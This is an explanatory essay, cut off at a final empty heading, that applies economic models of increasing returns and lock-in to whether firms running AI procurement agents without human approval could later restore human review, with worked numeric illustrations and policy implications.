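# Increasing returns and lock-in to AI agents that work without human review

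## What lock-in to unreviewed AI agents would mean

In economics, lock-in is a state in which no user of a technology gains by giving it up alone, even if all of them would gain by giving it up together. W. Brian Arthur and Paul David developed the idea in the 1980s to explain how a technology that becomes more valuable as more people adopt it can stay in use even when a better one exists. The same might happen with AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Some firms already run agents without human review, meaning that no one with the power to stop or change an agent's action or output checks it before it takes effect. If many firms organize their business around such agents, they may find it hard to restore review later. Few researchers have tested this directly, so the arguments rest mostly on economic theory, older technologies and early data about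 agents.

### Putting an approver back

In purchasing, agents already deal with other agents. On the software company Keelvar's platform, a buyer's agent invites suppliers to tender, collects their bids and recommends an award. *The Two-Sided Agentic Market in Enterprise Procurement*, by Keelvar's founder (Holland, 2026), reports that suppliers first responded with their own agents in December 2025. By July 2026 they did so in 1,420 tenders a month, about 8% of the platform's total. Half of all tenders in mid-2026 finished within about two hours of launch. These are a vendor's figures for its own customers, but the practice extends beyond them. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators to agree binding terms with suppliers.

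A manufacturer might buy packaging and freight through unreviewed AI agents and then, after a run of bad orders, want a person to approve each one. It would have to change its software so that orders can wait for approval and the approver can see the information the agent had. At ten minutes each, reviewing 3,000 orders a month would take 500 hours, or about three full-time jobs. Its contracts may oblige it to confirm a price within minutes. An order that the agent prepares at 2 a.m. would wait until morning, when the quoted freight price may no longer be available. The manufacturer can change its software and staffing by itself, but changing the contracts and response times also involves its suppliers, who may have organised their own work around instant answers.

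A firm that wants to restore human review may also have no old routine to go back to. Holland writes that most agent-run tenders on Keelvar's platform are for purchases that previously never went to tender, while tenders run by people have grown to around 1,700 a month. Human review would therefore often be new for small orders. It never fully stopped for large ones, since Holland still advises firms to require a person's approval above a spending threshold.

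### From approval to audit

Agent designs range from reviewed to low-oversight. In a reviewed design, the agent system and the workflow around it hold consequential actions until a human reviews them. In a low-oversight design, work proceeds without that review. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes four levels of oversight along this range. At the first, a person approves every action. At the second, the person approves significant steps and can take over at any time. At the third, the person approves only critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. At the fourth, the person observes, and any audit happens afterward.

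Approval holds an action back until someone agrees to it. Someone monitoring an agent may interrupt it, but the work does not wait for them. An auditor finds errors that have already had their effect. Only approval counts as human review here. In practice people combine all three. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, who set limits before a run, planned jointly with the agent, watched it work and checked the result. Checking finished code can still be review, because code does nothing until somebody puts it into use, whereas an order to a supplier takes effect at once. A firm may also be strict about some things and lax about others. In a survey of 203 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that careful review of code did not necessarily extend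 to careful approval of an agent's actions.

Doing without some review can be sensible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts the choice into an equation. Let *a* be the share of actions that no one reviews, *c* the cost of reviewing one action, *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β the extent to which errors spread through other unreviewed actions. The expected cost per action is then

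*T*(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + β*a*).

With β = 1.5, if a review costs twice the expected harm, the cheapest policy leaves a third of actions unreviewed. If it costs four times the expected harm or more, the cheapest policy is no review at all. The equation is a conceptual model without measured values. Nothing in it depends on the past or on other firms, so a firm goes back to reviewing more when the expected harm rises. Under this model, a firm could run unreviewed agents for years without being locked in. It would be locked in only if review became harder to restore because the firm or its trading partners had once done without it.

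### Increasing returns and David's three conditions

Economists usually look for that force in increasing returns to adoption, where the payoff from choosing a technology rises with the number who have already chosen it. Arthur's model of competing technologies starts from this assumption. Puffert, writing for the Economic History Association, traces these returns to both producers and users. Producers learn from experience, so their product gets cheaper or better. Users may benefit from network effects, where each user gains when others use the same or a compatible technology.

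*Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) explains that network effects can be direct or indirect. Telephone users gain directly when more people have telephones. Computer users gain indirectly when more people buy the same computer, because software makers then write more programs for it. A purchasing agent would benefit directly if more suppliers ran agents that answered immediately, and indirectly if its popularity led software firms to write more tools for it. Such tools are complements, a term that also covers the skills, contracts and services that make a technology more useful. The users and equipment already committed to a technology are its installed base.

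Many of these gains, such as a cheaper language model or a better link to the warehouse database, help an agent whether or not a person approves its orders. These shared returns go to users of both designs, while design-specific returns go only to users of one. If each new adopter improved both designs equally, adoption would give neither an advantage, however large the gains. Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, argues more generally that increasing returns neither imply path dependence nor follow from it. Path dependence means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events, and not only on present costs and preferences.

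More specific conditions come from David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, a study of the typewriter keyboard.

**Technical interrelatedness** means that one part of a system is worth having only if it fits the others. A typewriter was worth more to an office if typists had learned its keyboard, and a purchasing agent is worth more if it works well with suppliers' agents. If those agents withdraw any quote that isn't answered within ten minutes, a buyer's agent that stops to ask a person will lose the quote, however good that person's judgement.

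**Economies of scale.** The cost of using the whole system falls as more buyers and suppliers adopt it. Holland describes how a supplier encodes its pricing rules once and spreads the expense over many requests. Buyers' agents supply the steady flow of machine-readable requests that makes this worthwhile, and suppliers' agents make the buyers' agents more useful. This is limited evidence of lock-in to unreviewed agents, because the same pricing rules would serve a buyer who took a day to approve. Only the savings that depend on instant acceptance are specific to agents that work without review.

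**Quasi-irreversible investment** is spending that is hard to recover or redirect. In David's account, manufacturers adapted keyboards to typists because retraining the typists would have cost more. With agents, too, people may be more expensive to retrain than software is to change. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people who oversee agents for long periods lose the skills that oversight requires, and IMDA links the loss of what it calls tradecraft to business continuity. A firm might add an approval button in days but need years to train someone to use it well. As long as the firm keeps its experienced buyers, however, the same difference in cost favours review, because the firm can adapt the software to them. The strength of lock-in therefore depends on how fast the skills fade, and the position paper by Mitchell and colleagues relies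 largely on studies of other automation and of generative AI.

Puffert explains that the conditions have a greater effect together than any one has alone. Durable investment creates a switching cost, which is what an adopter must spend or give up to change technology. Interrelatedness and economies of scale make it impractical to change one piece at a time, which means many parties have to switch together and somebody has to organise them. A converter, which economists also call a gateway, can weaken lock-in. It is a device or software layer that lets incompatible technologies work together. In purchasing, a converter might keep a supplier's quote open under a provisional acceptance while a person decides.

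### Vendors, designs and a firm's own past

A firm can depend on a vendor without depending on a particular design. In Klemperer's definition, a buyer faces switching costs between sellers when it has made an investment specific to its current seller and would have to repeat it for a new one. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) applies Arthur's ideas to agents that write software, and describes organisations that become tied to a platform, an infrastructure provider, or the AI models and tools they use to produce their software. Schieferdecker recommends open standards and interoperable interfaces, which would make it easier for these organisations to leave.

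Being free to change vendors would not bring review back if every vendor sold only low-oversight agents. A firm tied to one vendor, however, can restore review immediately if the vendor's product has a working approval setting. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, write that early choices can lock in customers "or even markets", and lock-in to a class of design is lock-in of a market.

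A firm may also keep its unreviewed agents simply because it has already paid for them. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis's 1995 critique of the path-dependence literature, mentions the firm that keeps inferior equipment because running it costs less than buying and running something better. Puffert calls this the most trivial form of path dependence, since it ends when the equipment wears out. Considering what a newcomer with nothing invested would choose helps distinguish this case from lock-in through other firms' choices. If the newcomer would choose reviewed agents, only past spending is holding established firms back, and review should return as they replace their systems. If the newcomer would also go without review, because its suppliers' agents do not wait for it, the obstacle is in how firms deal with each other.

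Productivity pressure inside a firm can look like lock-in. According to *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI agents, organisations under this pressure ratchet up delegation. The framework therefore requires that any delegated task can return to a person without friction or stigma. This increase can happen without a network effect, and a single determined manager might reverse it.

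### Regret and inefficiency

Even a firm that cannot go back to human review may not have made a mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis divide path dependence into three degrees. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but causes no loss, as when a firm lets agents reorder pallet wrap without review, foresees the consequences and remains content with them. In second-degree path dependence, the choice proves worse than some alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. The result is regrettable and costly to change, but not inefficient given what people knew. In third-degree path dependence, the result is inefficient and could be remedied. A feasible better arrangement exists, or existed when people made the choice, and they did not take it although the necessary knowledge was available. Liebowitz and Margolis think the third degree is rare because people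 who would gain from a change will usually pay to bring it about.

On this scheme, firms that want review back but find it too expensive may show only second-degree path dependence. Suppose ten firms would together gain 15 million dollars by restoring review, and would spend 10 million on new software, staff and contracts. Someone must also persuade the firms and their suppliers to move at the same time, and Liebowitz and Margolis treat that cost like any other. If it is 6 million, the total of 16 million exceeds the gain and the firms do better to stay as they are. If it is 3 million, the firms forgo a net gain of 2 million by staying, which is third-degree path dependence.

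The inefficiency can also come from an earlier decision. If firms today have good reason to expect that they will need review, and could keep it cheaply, dropping it is a third-degree error even if restoring it later would cost too much.

Defenders of path dependence argue that cases which cannot be remedied are also interesting. Puffert points out that their examples typically involve imperfect foresight, and that David and Arthur use "lock-in" to mean a stable outcome that cannot be remedied if it is inefficient. Klemperer notes that adopters could in theory coordinate through contracts conditional on what others do, but that such contracts seem uncommon. Both points matter for AI agents, which firms are adopting with little record of the agents' long-run errors. They give firms reason to be careful before giving up review, but they do not show that restoring it later would be worth the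 money.

Liebowitz and Margolis measure efficiency by the total benefit to society, so harm to outsiders counts. In the case where return costs 16 million and brings the firms 15 million, suppose it would also spare other people 5 million in losses, such as those of clinics that miss deliveries when agents misdirect freight. The total benefit is then 20 million and return is worthwhile, but the firms still have no reason to do it.

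Such harm is not itself evidence of lock-in, because it can occur even at a new firm. In the equation above, again with β = 1.5, a firm whose reviews cost 4 dollars each and whose own expected loss per unreviewed action is 1 dollar will review nothing. If each unreviewed action also costs outsiders 1 dollar, total cost is lowest when the firm reviews two-thirds of actions. The harm to outsiders may justify a legal duty to review, provided the benefits also cover the cost of administering the law, but it does not explain why a firm that wants review cannot have it.

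### The tests for harmful lock-in

To show that firms are locked in to low-oversight agents at a loss, one has to establish three things.

Lock-in to unreviewed agents means forgoing review only if a reviewed alternative is feasible. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that oversight is difficult where many agents interact at superhuman speed, and that its cost can defeat the purpose of using agents. IMDA likewise considers continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. Unreviewed agents should therefore be compared with agents that need human approval for consequential actions, as with Holland's spending threshold, rather than with agents supervised at every step. Where even that approval is unworkable, firms have no feasible reviewed alternative to give up.

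Lock-in also requires a self-reinforcing mechanism specific to unreviewed agents, so that each adoption makes them more attractive relative to reviewed ones. This would happen, for example, if suppliers shortened the time their quotes stay valid because most buyers now accept at once, leaving buyers who still review purchases less time to approve them. Neither rapid growth in the use of agents nor one firm's past spending is enough to establish such a mechanism.

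Finally, the joint benefits of switching, including the harm spared to outsiders, must exceed the costs, including the expense of organising the move. Otherwise, firms would be no better off leaving the low-oversight design together, even if they could not leave it one by one.

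## Arthur's model of competing technologies, worked for AI agents

Increasing returns can lead a whole market to adopt one of two technologies even if nobody intends it and many adopters would have preferred the other. Arthur presented a simple model of this process in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and then in an article, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his *Preface to Increasing Returns and Path Dependence in the Economy* (1994), he recalls that the paper spent six years with journal editors and referees, at a time when many economists were sceptical of increasing returns. The model can be used to work out how large the gains specific to low-oversight AI agents must be before firms acting individually can no longer return to human review.

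### Two types of firm arriving in random order

In the model, two new technologies compete to replace an outdated one. Each adopter uses its old equipment until it wears out, then must immediately choose one of the new technologies, which it keeps. Adopters know what each technology offers when they choose, but they do not try to predict what later adopters will do. Nobody owns either technology or sets its price.

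The two technologies can stand for a low-oversight design and a reviewed design, and the adopters for two types of firm in equal numbers. Speed-first firms, perhaps freight brokers, naturally prefer the low-oversight design. Assurance-first firms, perhaps hospital pharmacies, naturally prefer the reviewed one. A firm's payoff from a design is a fixed value, which expresses this preference, plus a gain for every firm that has already adopted the design. If *n* firms have adopted the low-oversight design and *m* the reviewed design, the payoffs are:

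| | Low-oversight design | Reviewed design |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-first firm | *a*₁ + *rn* | *b*₁ + *rm* |
| Assurance-first firm | *a*₂ + *sn* | *b*₂ + *sm* |

Speed-first firms have *a*₁ > *b*₁ and assurance-first firms have *b*₂ > *a*₂. The numbers *r* and *s* measure the increasing returns.

Arthur imagines an observer who knows all of this except the order in which the firms will choose. The order depends on what he calls historical small events, such as when a firm's old system fails. To the observer, the next firm is equally likely to be of either type.

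Each newcomer's choice depends on the lead of the low-oversight design, *d* = *n* − *m*. While the lead is small, every firm follows its natural preference. The lead rises by one when a speed-first firm arrives and falls by one when an assurance-first firm does, like a gambler's winnings on a fair coin. Mathematicians call this a random walk. An assurance-first firm gives up its preference when *a*₂ + *sn* exceeds *b*₂ + *sm*, which happens once the lead passes

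*U* = (*b*₂ − *a*₂)/*s*.

In the same way, a speed-first firm turns to the reviewed design once that design is ahead by more than

*L* = (*a*₁ − *b*₁)/*r*.

Once the walk passes either point, all newcomers choose the design that is ahead, so its lead can only grow. The two points are therefore absorbing barriers, from which the walk cannot return. A random walk between two such barriers eventually reaches one of them with probability one.

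The barrier distances also give the odds. Let *p*(*d*) be the probability that the low-oversight design wins from a lead of *d*. The next firm moves the lead up or down by one with equal probability, so

*p*(*d*) = ½*p*(*d* + 1) + ½*p*(*d* − 1).

Each value is the average of its two neighbours, so *p* rises in a straight line from 0 at −*L* to 1 at *U*. When neither design has a lead, the low-oversight design wins with probability *L*/(*L* + *U*). Its chances improve as its own barrier gets closer or its rival's gets farther away. The expected number of adoptions before one design wins follows from a similar equation, with 1 added for each step, and equals *U* × *L*.

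### An illustration

Suppose that speed-first firms value the low-oversight design at 10 and the reviewed design at 8, that assurance-first firms value them at 6 and 9, and that each past adopter adds 0.1 to the design it chose. These numbers are an illustration, not estimates. The low-oversight design needs a lead of 3/0.1 = 30 to win over assurance-first firms, and the reviewed design needs a lead of 2/0.1 = 20 to win over speed-first firms. The low-oversight design therefore wins with probability 20/50, or 40%, and the contest lasts 600 adoptions on average. (Both figures are slightly higher if a firm that is exactly indifferent keeps to its natural preference.)

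The reviewed design is better for these firms as a group, because its average value across the two types is 0.5 higher when both designs have the same number of adopters. The low-oversight design still wins two times in five because of the order in which firms happen to arrive.

Chance has this much influence only when the two types are close to equal in number. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix that restates the model, gives the formula for unequal numbers. If *q* is the ratio of assurance-first to speed-first arrivals, the low-oversight design wins with probability

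(1 − *q*ᴸ)/(1 − *q*ᴸ⁺ᵁ).

If 51% of arriving firms are speed-first, the chance that their preferred design wins rises from 40% to 64%. At 55% the chance is 98%, and at 45% it is 0.2%. Finding out what share of firms put speed first may be more useful for predicting the winner than following the accidents of early adoption.

Stronger returns give the chance order of arrivals more influence again. If each adopter adds 0.5 rather than 0.1, the barriers shrink to leads of 6 and 4, and a short run of speed-first arrivals can lock the market in to the low-oversight design. If 45% of firms are speed-first, that design then wins 19% of the time. In the simulations in *Backing the Wrong Horse*, a thesis on technologies that adopters choose in sequence, stronger learning effects also made the market lock in sooner and made it more likely to lock in to an inferior technology.

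### Four properties of increasing returns

Arthur draws four conclusions about markets with increasing returns. The outcome may be inefficient, even though every adopter makes the best choice available at the time. It becomes inflexible, meaning a small change to the payoffs no longer alters anyone's choice. It is unpredictable, since the observer can calculate the odds but not forecast the market shares. It is also non-ergodic, meaning small events do not average out over time, so a different order of arrival can produce a different winner.

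Adopters can settle on the worse technology even without chance events. Liebowitz and Margolis discuss an example from Arthur's 1989 article in which all adopters are alike. The first adopter gets 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, but B improves faster with use. Everyone chooses A because nobody gains by being the first to choose B. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that the size of the mistake depends on how the payoffs are interpreted. B is the better choice for any market of more than 30 adopters if early adopters also benefit when others join later, but only for markets of more than 50 if each adopter's payoff is fixed when it chooses.

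Under constant returns, where *r* and *s* are zero, there are no barriers, and speed-first firms always choose the low-oversight design while assurance-first firms always choose the reviewed one. The lead still wanders, but its typical size grows only with the square root of the number of adopters. After 10,000 adoptions, the lead would typically be around 100, so each design would have within about half a percentage point of half the market. The outcome is efficient, predictable and ergodic, but not flexible, because a very small subsidy would not change any firm's choice.

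Under diminishing returns, a design becomes less attractive as more firms adopt it. For example, firms with reviewed agents might bid up the wages of experienced approvers, and firms with low-oversight agents might bid up the price of insurance against the agents' errors. When one design got far enough ahead, both types of firm would choose the other design, so the barriers would push the lead back instead of absorbing it. The market again approaches an even split whatever the order of arrival, and even a small subsidy affects some later choices. Arthur's usual example is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out.

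An outcome can depend on history without one technology taking the whole market. Arthur's early work drew on the Pólya urn, a process in probability theory that starts with one red and one white ball in an urn. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it can settle anywhere between zero and one, depending largely on the first few draws. With the mathematicians Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski, Arthur extended the process so that the probability of adding each colour could be any function of the current shares. The extended process suits a market in which firms differ by degrees instead of falling into two types. As one technology's lead grows, more and more firms give up their natural preference, without a whole type doing so at once.

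*Dynamic increasing returns and innovation diffusion* (Dosi, Moneta and Stepanova, 2019) fitted urn processes to the spread of motor ships in several European countries and reproduced the S-shaped curve that new technologies often follow. This supports positive feedback as a description of how a technology spreads, but it does not show that a worse technology can win, since a better one can follow the same curve.

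### Discovering a harm after adoption

In Arthur's model, an adopter's payoff is fixed when it chooses a technology. This assumption fits a steam engine better than an AI agent, which receives software updates and may become more useful as more suppliers respond to it instantly. To study a return to human review, the illustration must let every user's payoff depend on the current number of users and let firms reconsider their choice.

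Suppose that 200 firms, half of each type, all use the low-oversight design. They then discover a harm that costs each of them 5, perhaps fraudulent orders that an approver would have caught. Their payoffs are now:

| | Stays | Leaves alone | Everyone leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-first firm | 10 + 20 − 5 = 25 | 8 | 8 + 20 = 28 |
| Assurance-first firm | 6 + 20 − 5 = 21 | 9 | 9 + 20 = 29 |

A speed-first firm that restores review alone loses 17, and an assurance-first firm that does so loses 12. If all 200 firms restore it together, each speed-first firm gains 3 and each assurance-first firm gains 8, for a total of 1,100 before switching costs. If switching cost more than 5.5 per firm on average, the firms as a group would do better to stay as they are.

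An assurance-first newcomer would also get a payoff of 21 from the low-oversight design and 9 from the reviewed one, so past spending does not explain why the firms stay with the low-oversight design.

If the firms had known of the harm from the start, the low-oversight design would have been worth 5 to speed-first firms and 1 to assurance-first firms, and every firm would have chosen the reviewed design. If firms learn of the harm partway through, what newcomers choose depends on the low-oversight design's lead. Below a lead of 30, both types choose the reviewed design, and the lead shrinks. Above 80, both still choose the low-oversight design. Between 30 and 80, each type follows its own preference, and either design can still win.

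Before anyone knows of the harm, a lead of 30 is also the point beyond which every newcomer chooses the low-oversight design. The lead then reaches 80 after only 50 more adoptions. Evidence that arrives after the lead reaches 80 will not change what newcomers choose unless the harm is greater than 5. At ten adoptions a year, firms would have five years to find the problem, and at ten a week they would have five weeks.

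### When both designs share the gains

So far, each adoption has benefited only the design that the firm chose. Suppose instead that 80% of the gain is shared, so an adoption still adds 0.1 to the chosen design but also adds 0.08 to the other. Only the 0.02 difference affects the choice between them. The barriers move out to leads of 3/0.02 = 150 for the low-oversight design and 2/0.02 = 100 for the reviewed design. With equal numbers of each type of firm, the low-oversight design still wins 40% of the time, but lock-in now takes 15,000 adoptions on average instead of 600. In a market of a few thousand firms, all of them would often have chosen before either design locked in.

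*Competing Technologies* (2010) reports a similar effect in simulations of Arthur's original model with 10,000 adopters. The market locked in with the initial settings, but often did not when the returns coefficients were halved. Halving them doubles the distance to each barrier, which quadruples the expected time to lock-in.

If most gains were shared, the same 200 firms would also respond differently to the harm. A market would then seldom reach this position, but it allows a direct comparison. An assurance-first firm still gets 21 by staying. If it leaves on its own, it now gets 9 + 16 = 25, a gain of 4, because it keeps the shared part of the gains from 200 adoptions. A speed-first firm gets 25 by staying and 24 by leaving, so it stays.

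Each departure reduces the low-oversight design's lead by two and the advantage of staying by 0.04. After 25 assurance-first firms have left, speed-first firms are indifferent between staying and leaving, and after a few more departures they want to leave too. The whole market could return to human review without an agreement or a subsidy.

In both versions, an adopter adds 0.1 to its own design, and the total gain to a market that uses a single design is the same. The versions differ only in how much of that gain a firm loses when it leaves. In this example, assurance-first firms can leave unaided if less than 40% of the gain is design-specific. At 40%, they would lose 200 × 0.04 = 8 by leaving, which is exactly how much they prefer review after the harm. Above 40%, no firm leaves alone. Firms could therefore return to review easily even if the gains from AI agents were very large, provided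 most of those gains were shared. Smaller gains could still cause lock-in if they depended on acting without approval.

Arthur notes that switching barriers also appear when the returns to one technology depend on the number of adopters of the other. Crimaldi, Nutarelli and Ghiglietti separate similar effects in their model of patents, with one term for self-reinforcing success within a technological field and another for spillovers between fields. A comparable study of AI agents would need to separate returns shared across agent designs from those specific to one design. How far existing agent tools favour one design is an empirical question.

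Sharing the gains may come too late to help. In *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*, Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009) report that once a simulated market had locked in, changing the strength of the network effects, even by orders of magnitude, was unlikely to release it. By then the leading technology may be far ahead. If the low-oversight design led by 1,000 firms, a design-specific gain of 0.02 per adopter would add up to 20, more than enough to keep assurance-first firms from leaving after the harm.

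### How far the assumptions matter

**Irrevocable choices.** Arthur's adopters cannot reverse their choices. Letting firms do so in this model can speed up lock-in. Once the low-oversight design leads by more than 30, assurance-first firms that already use reviewed agents would also gain by switching to it. In Arthur's version, these firms remain as a shrinking minority, but if they can switch, they leave too, and the reviewed design may disappear. Switching costs slow this down. A firm that would have to spend 2 to switch would wait until the lead reached 50. After the harm, being able to switch does not help a firm that would lose 12 by acting alone.

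**No foresight.** Arthur's adopters must choose as soon as their old equipment fails, and they consider only current payoffs. Liebowitz and Margolis object that people who understood the payoffs would behave differently. If each adopter kept the payoff it had on the day it chose, everyone would want to wait and let others go first. If payoffs rose for all users as more joined, informed adopters would choose the technology that would be best at the market's final size. Arthur's 1989 article, however, concludes that rational expectations about later choices can make lock-in worse. In the illustration, the firms would have needed to foresee the harm as well as forecast adoption correctly to avoid the problem.

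Arthur's model leaves out prices, but the owner of a technology can offer early adopters a discount and recover the money from later ones. Liebowitz and Margolis recast Arthur's example with technologies A and B as a choice between two cities, each with a single landowner. They calculate that with 100 adopters, the owner of the better site could profitably spend up to 2,090 on attracting them, and the owner of the worse site only 1,450. A vendor of reviewed agents could use the same strategy, which is a serious objection to the idea that a worse design will win through a small early lead.

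The strategy works only if the vendor can later charge for the gains it creates. Some gains from AI agents will belong to no vendor, such as suppliers' willingness to hold a quote open until a person has approved it. A vendor also has no reason to spend money preventing harms that nobody has discovered or that fall on people who are not its customers.

The illustration assumes that returns never level off, so the thousandth adopter adds as much as the first. It seems more likely that a firm's agent benefits greatly from the first fifty suppliers that respond instantly and much less from the next fifty. Arthur accepts that if returns level off, the market gradually comes to look like one with constant returns, and both technologies can survive. Suppose the gains in the original example, where nothing is shared, stop growing at 50 adopters, at a value of 5. After the harm, an assurance-first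 firm gets 6 by staying and 9 by leaving on its own, so it leaves. Speed-first firms stay at first, because staying gives them 10 and leaving gives them 8, but they follow once more than 20 others have left.

Bassanini and Dosi, in *Competing Technologies, Technological Monopolies and the Role of Convergence*, show that unbounded increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for one technology to take the whole market. The outcome depends on how strong the returns are relative to the differences between adopters. An earlier version, *Competing Technologies, International Diffusion and the Rate of Convergence*, attributes the usual view to a misreading of Arthur's model. The result matters for AI agents because an error harms some firms much more than others. A pharmacy that would lose its licence for dispensing without review will keep using reviewed agents however many freight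 brokers use unreviewed ones, and demand from such pharmacies may be enough to keep vendors of reviewed agents in business.

Of these assumptions, the one about levelling off probably overstates the danger most. Lock-in can still happen if returns level off, provided the design-specific gains are larger than what firms would get from restoring review. In the illustration, a gain that stopped growing at 9 would still keep any firm from leaving on its own.

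### Subsidies before and after lock-in

A government that wanted to preserve human review could pay firms to adopt reviewed agents. Arthur's analysis implies that the effect would depend heavily on when it paid. In the illustration, with no shared gains, a subsidy of 1 for each adopter of the reviewed design, starting before the first firm chooses, reduces the chance that the low-oversight design wins from 40% to 20%. The subsidy narrows the speed-first firms' preference for low oversight to 1 and widens the assurance-first firms' preference for review to 4, which moves the barriers to leads of 10 and 40. With a subsidy of 2.1, every firm would choose review, and the government could stop paying after 21 adoptions, at a total cost of about 44.

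The same subsidy of 1 would achieve nothing once all 200 firms had adopted the low-oversight design and discovered the harm. Even with the subsidy, an assurance-first firm that abandoned the design on its own would be 11 worse off, and a speed-first firm would be 16 worse off. Arthur concludes that small subsidies cannot bring back a technology that the market has excluded, because the gap in returns keeps widening as more adopters join the leader.

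Large subsidies can work, but Arthur warns that they put policy on a "razor-edge", since they may drive out the leading technology. The same risk arises in the illustration. Suppose the government pays assurance-first firms to leave one by one, giving each just enough to cover its loss. The first needs 12, and each later firm needs 0.2 less than the one before. If the programme ends after 50 firms, it will have spent 355, and those firms would still gain by going back. Paying ten more firms would cost only another 11. The remaining assurance-first firms would then leave without payment, and the speed-first firms would follow.

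Early action is much cheaper, but a government has to act before it has much evidence. Arthur recommends tilting the process at the outset where the government clearly favours one outcome, but acknowledges that the eventual returns to a technology can be hard to judge and that exploring many unfamiliar technologies is costly. No one knows about the harm at the start of the illustration, so a government that subsidised reviewed agents then would be relying on a general belief that some serious harm was likely. If none appeared, it would have paid speed-first firms to use a design that suited them less.

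Dolfsma and Leydesdorff argue that a market locked in by the interaction of technology and demand needs a third force to break out, and they suggest political decision-making as one. A legal duty to have humans review certain agent actions would be such a force. It would apply to all firms at once, so no firm would have to give up the benefits of the common design on its own.

A government could also try to keep the choice open without deciding which design is better. In the illustration, it would need to keep the low-oversight design's lead below 30 until firms had enough experience to discover serious harms. If they discovered the harms in time, every later newcomer would choose review even without a subsidy. Having both designs share more of the gains would also help keep the choice open, because the low-oversight design would then need a larger lead before firms that prefer review would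 adopt it.

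## Models of expectations, joint switching and rivalry

The firms in Arthur's model consider only who has already adopted each technology, and nobody owns the technologies. In practice, firms also think about who will adopt next, and vendors may pay them to choose early. Expectations and payments can end lock-in that would persist under Arthur's assumptions, but they can also prolong it.

### Switching together

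In the 200-firm illustration, no firm would restore human review alone after discovering the harm, although all would gain by restoring it together. Now suppose the firms decide one after another, see each earlier decision and know each other's payoffs. If the first 199 have restored review, the last will too, because otherwise it would be the only firm left on the low-oversight design. The 199th firm can predict this, so it restores review if the 198 before it have done so. The same reasoning applies to each earlier firm, so the first restores review because it knows the others will follow.

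The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner used this argument in the mid-1980s to show that identical, fully informed firms will switch together from an inferior technology without a subsidy or an agreement. But a little doubt can stop them. Consider an assurance-first firm that expects either all the others to follow it or none. By moving first, it gets 29 if they follow and 9 if they don't, while staying gets it 21. It therefore moves only if it thinks the chance of being followed is above 60%. A speed-first firm would have to be more than 85% sure.

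Farrell and Saloner traced such doubt to uncertainty about what other firms want. Suppose two trading partners both use unreviewed agents, and let *v* be what a firm would gain if both restored review. Each firm knows its own *v*, but its partner's could be anything between −10 and 4, with every value equally likely. If only one firm restores review, each loses 6. A firm can restore review this year, or wait and decide next year after seeing what its partner did.

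Next year, a firm whose partner has already moved will follow if its *v* is above −6, because staying behind would cost it 6. The chance that a partner will refuse to follow is therefore 4/14, and a firm that moves first can expect *v* − 6 × 4/14. A firm that waits gets *v* only if its partner moves first. If *v*\* is the value at which a firm is indifferent between moving and waiting, then

*v*\* − 12/7 = *v*\*(4 − *v*\*)/14,

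which gives *v*\* = 2. Firms above 2 restore review at once. Those between −6 and 2 will follow but never lead. When both firms lie between 0 and 2, both want a joint return and neither begins it, which economists call excess inertia. In this example it happens to a quarter of the pairs in which both firms want review back.

Talking helps firms that agree. If each says beforehand whether it favours a joint return, two firms with *v* between 0 and 2 will discover that they both do. But talking can increase inertia when firms disagree. If a firm learns that its partner is opposed, it knows that the partner's *v* is below 0, so the chance of a refusal rises from 4/14 to 4/10. The firm will then lead only if its own *v* is above 2.4, even though many opposed partners would have followed it. Farrell and Saloner found both effects in their model.

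Firms also have reason to wait if the change is gradual. Supply contracts expire at different times, so the first firms to restore review must deal with partners that have not yet done so. If the payoffs in the 200-firm illustration are annual, an assurance-first firm that moves two years before the rest loses 24, and then needs three years of the joint gain of 8 to recover it. In later work, Farrell and Saloner found that such transitional costs can cause excess inertia. They also found that excess momentum is possible, because early adopters of a new technology ignore the losses of users left behind on the old one. Firms might thus abandon review through excess momentum, as newcomers choose low-oversight agents and leave the users of reviewed agents with fewer compatible partners. Excess inertia might then keep firms from restoring review.

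### Owners who pay for adoption

A technology's owner can overcome firms' reluctance by paying them to adopt it. Katz and Shapiro (1986), in *Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities*, call such an owner a sponsor and model sponsors that accept early losses in the hope of profiting once their technology dominates the market.

Suppose that 100 firms choose an agent design this year and 100 more next year, and that each user is worth 0.1 to every other user of the same design. Every firm values the reviewed design 2 more than the low-oversight one. If only the low-oversight design has a sponsor, the sponsor can win over this year's firms by paying them slightly more than 2 each, or about 200 in total. Next year's firms then gain 10 from joining this year's, so the sponsor can charge each of them up to 8 and take in 800. The worse design wins because nobody has a reason to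 make the same investment in the better one.

Katz and Shapiro find that when both designs have sponsors, the technology that will be superior later has the advantage. Suppose next year's firms will value the low-oversight design at 1.5 more than the reviewed one, perhaps because they expect AI models to make fewer errors by then. Winning this year's firms is then worth 1,150 to the sponsor of the low-oversight design and 850 to its rival. The low-oversight sponsor can win even after compensating this year's firms for the 200 they lose by giving up review. Firms as a group are worse off, because next year's firms gain only 150. Vendors who expect review to become unnecessary could therefore draw firms away from review while the firms still need it. A vendor whose product works equally well with or without approval has no such incentive, because it earns the same whichever design wins.

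### Displacing a favoured incumbent

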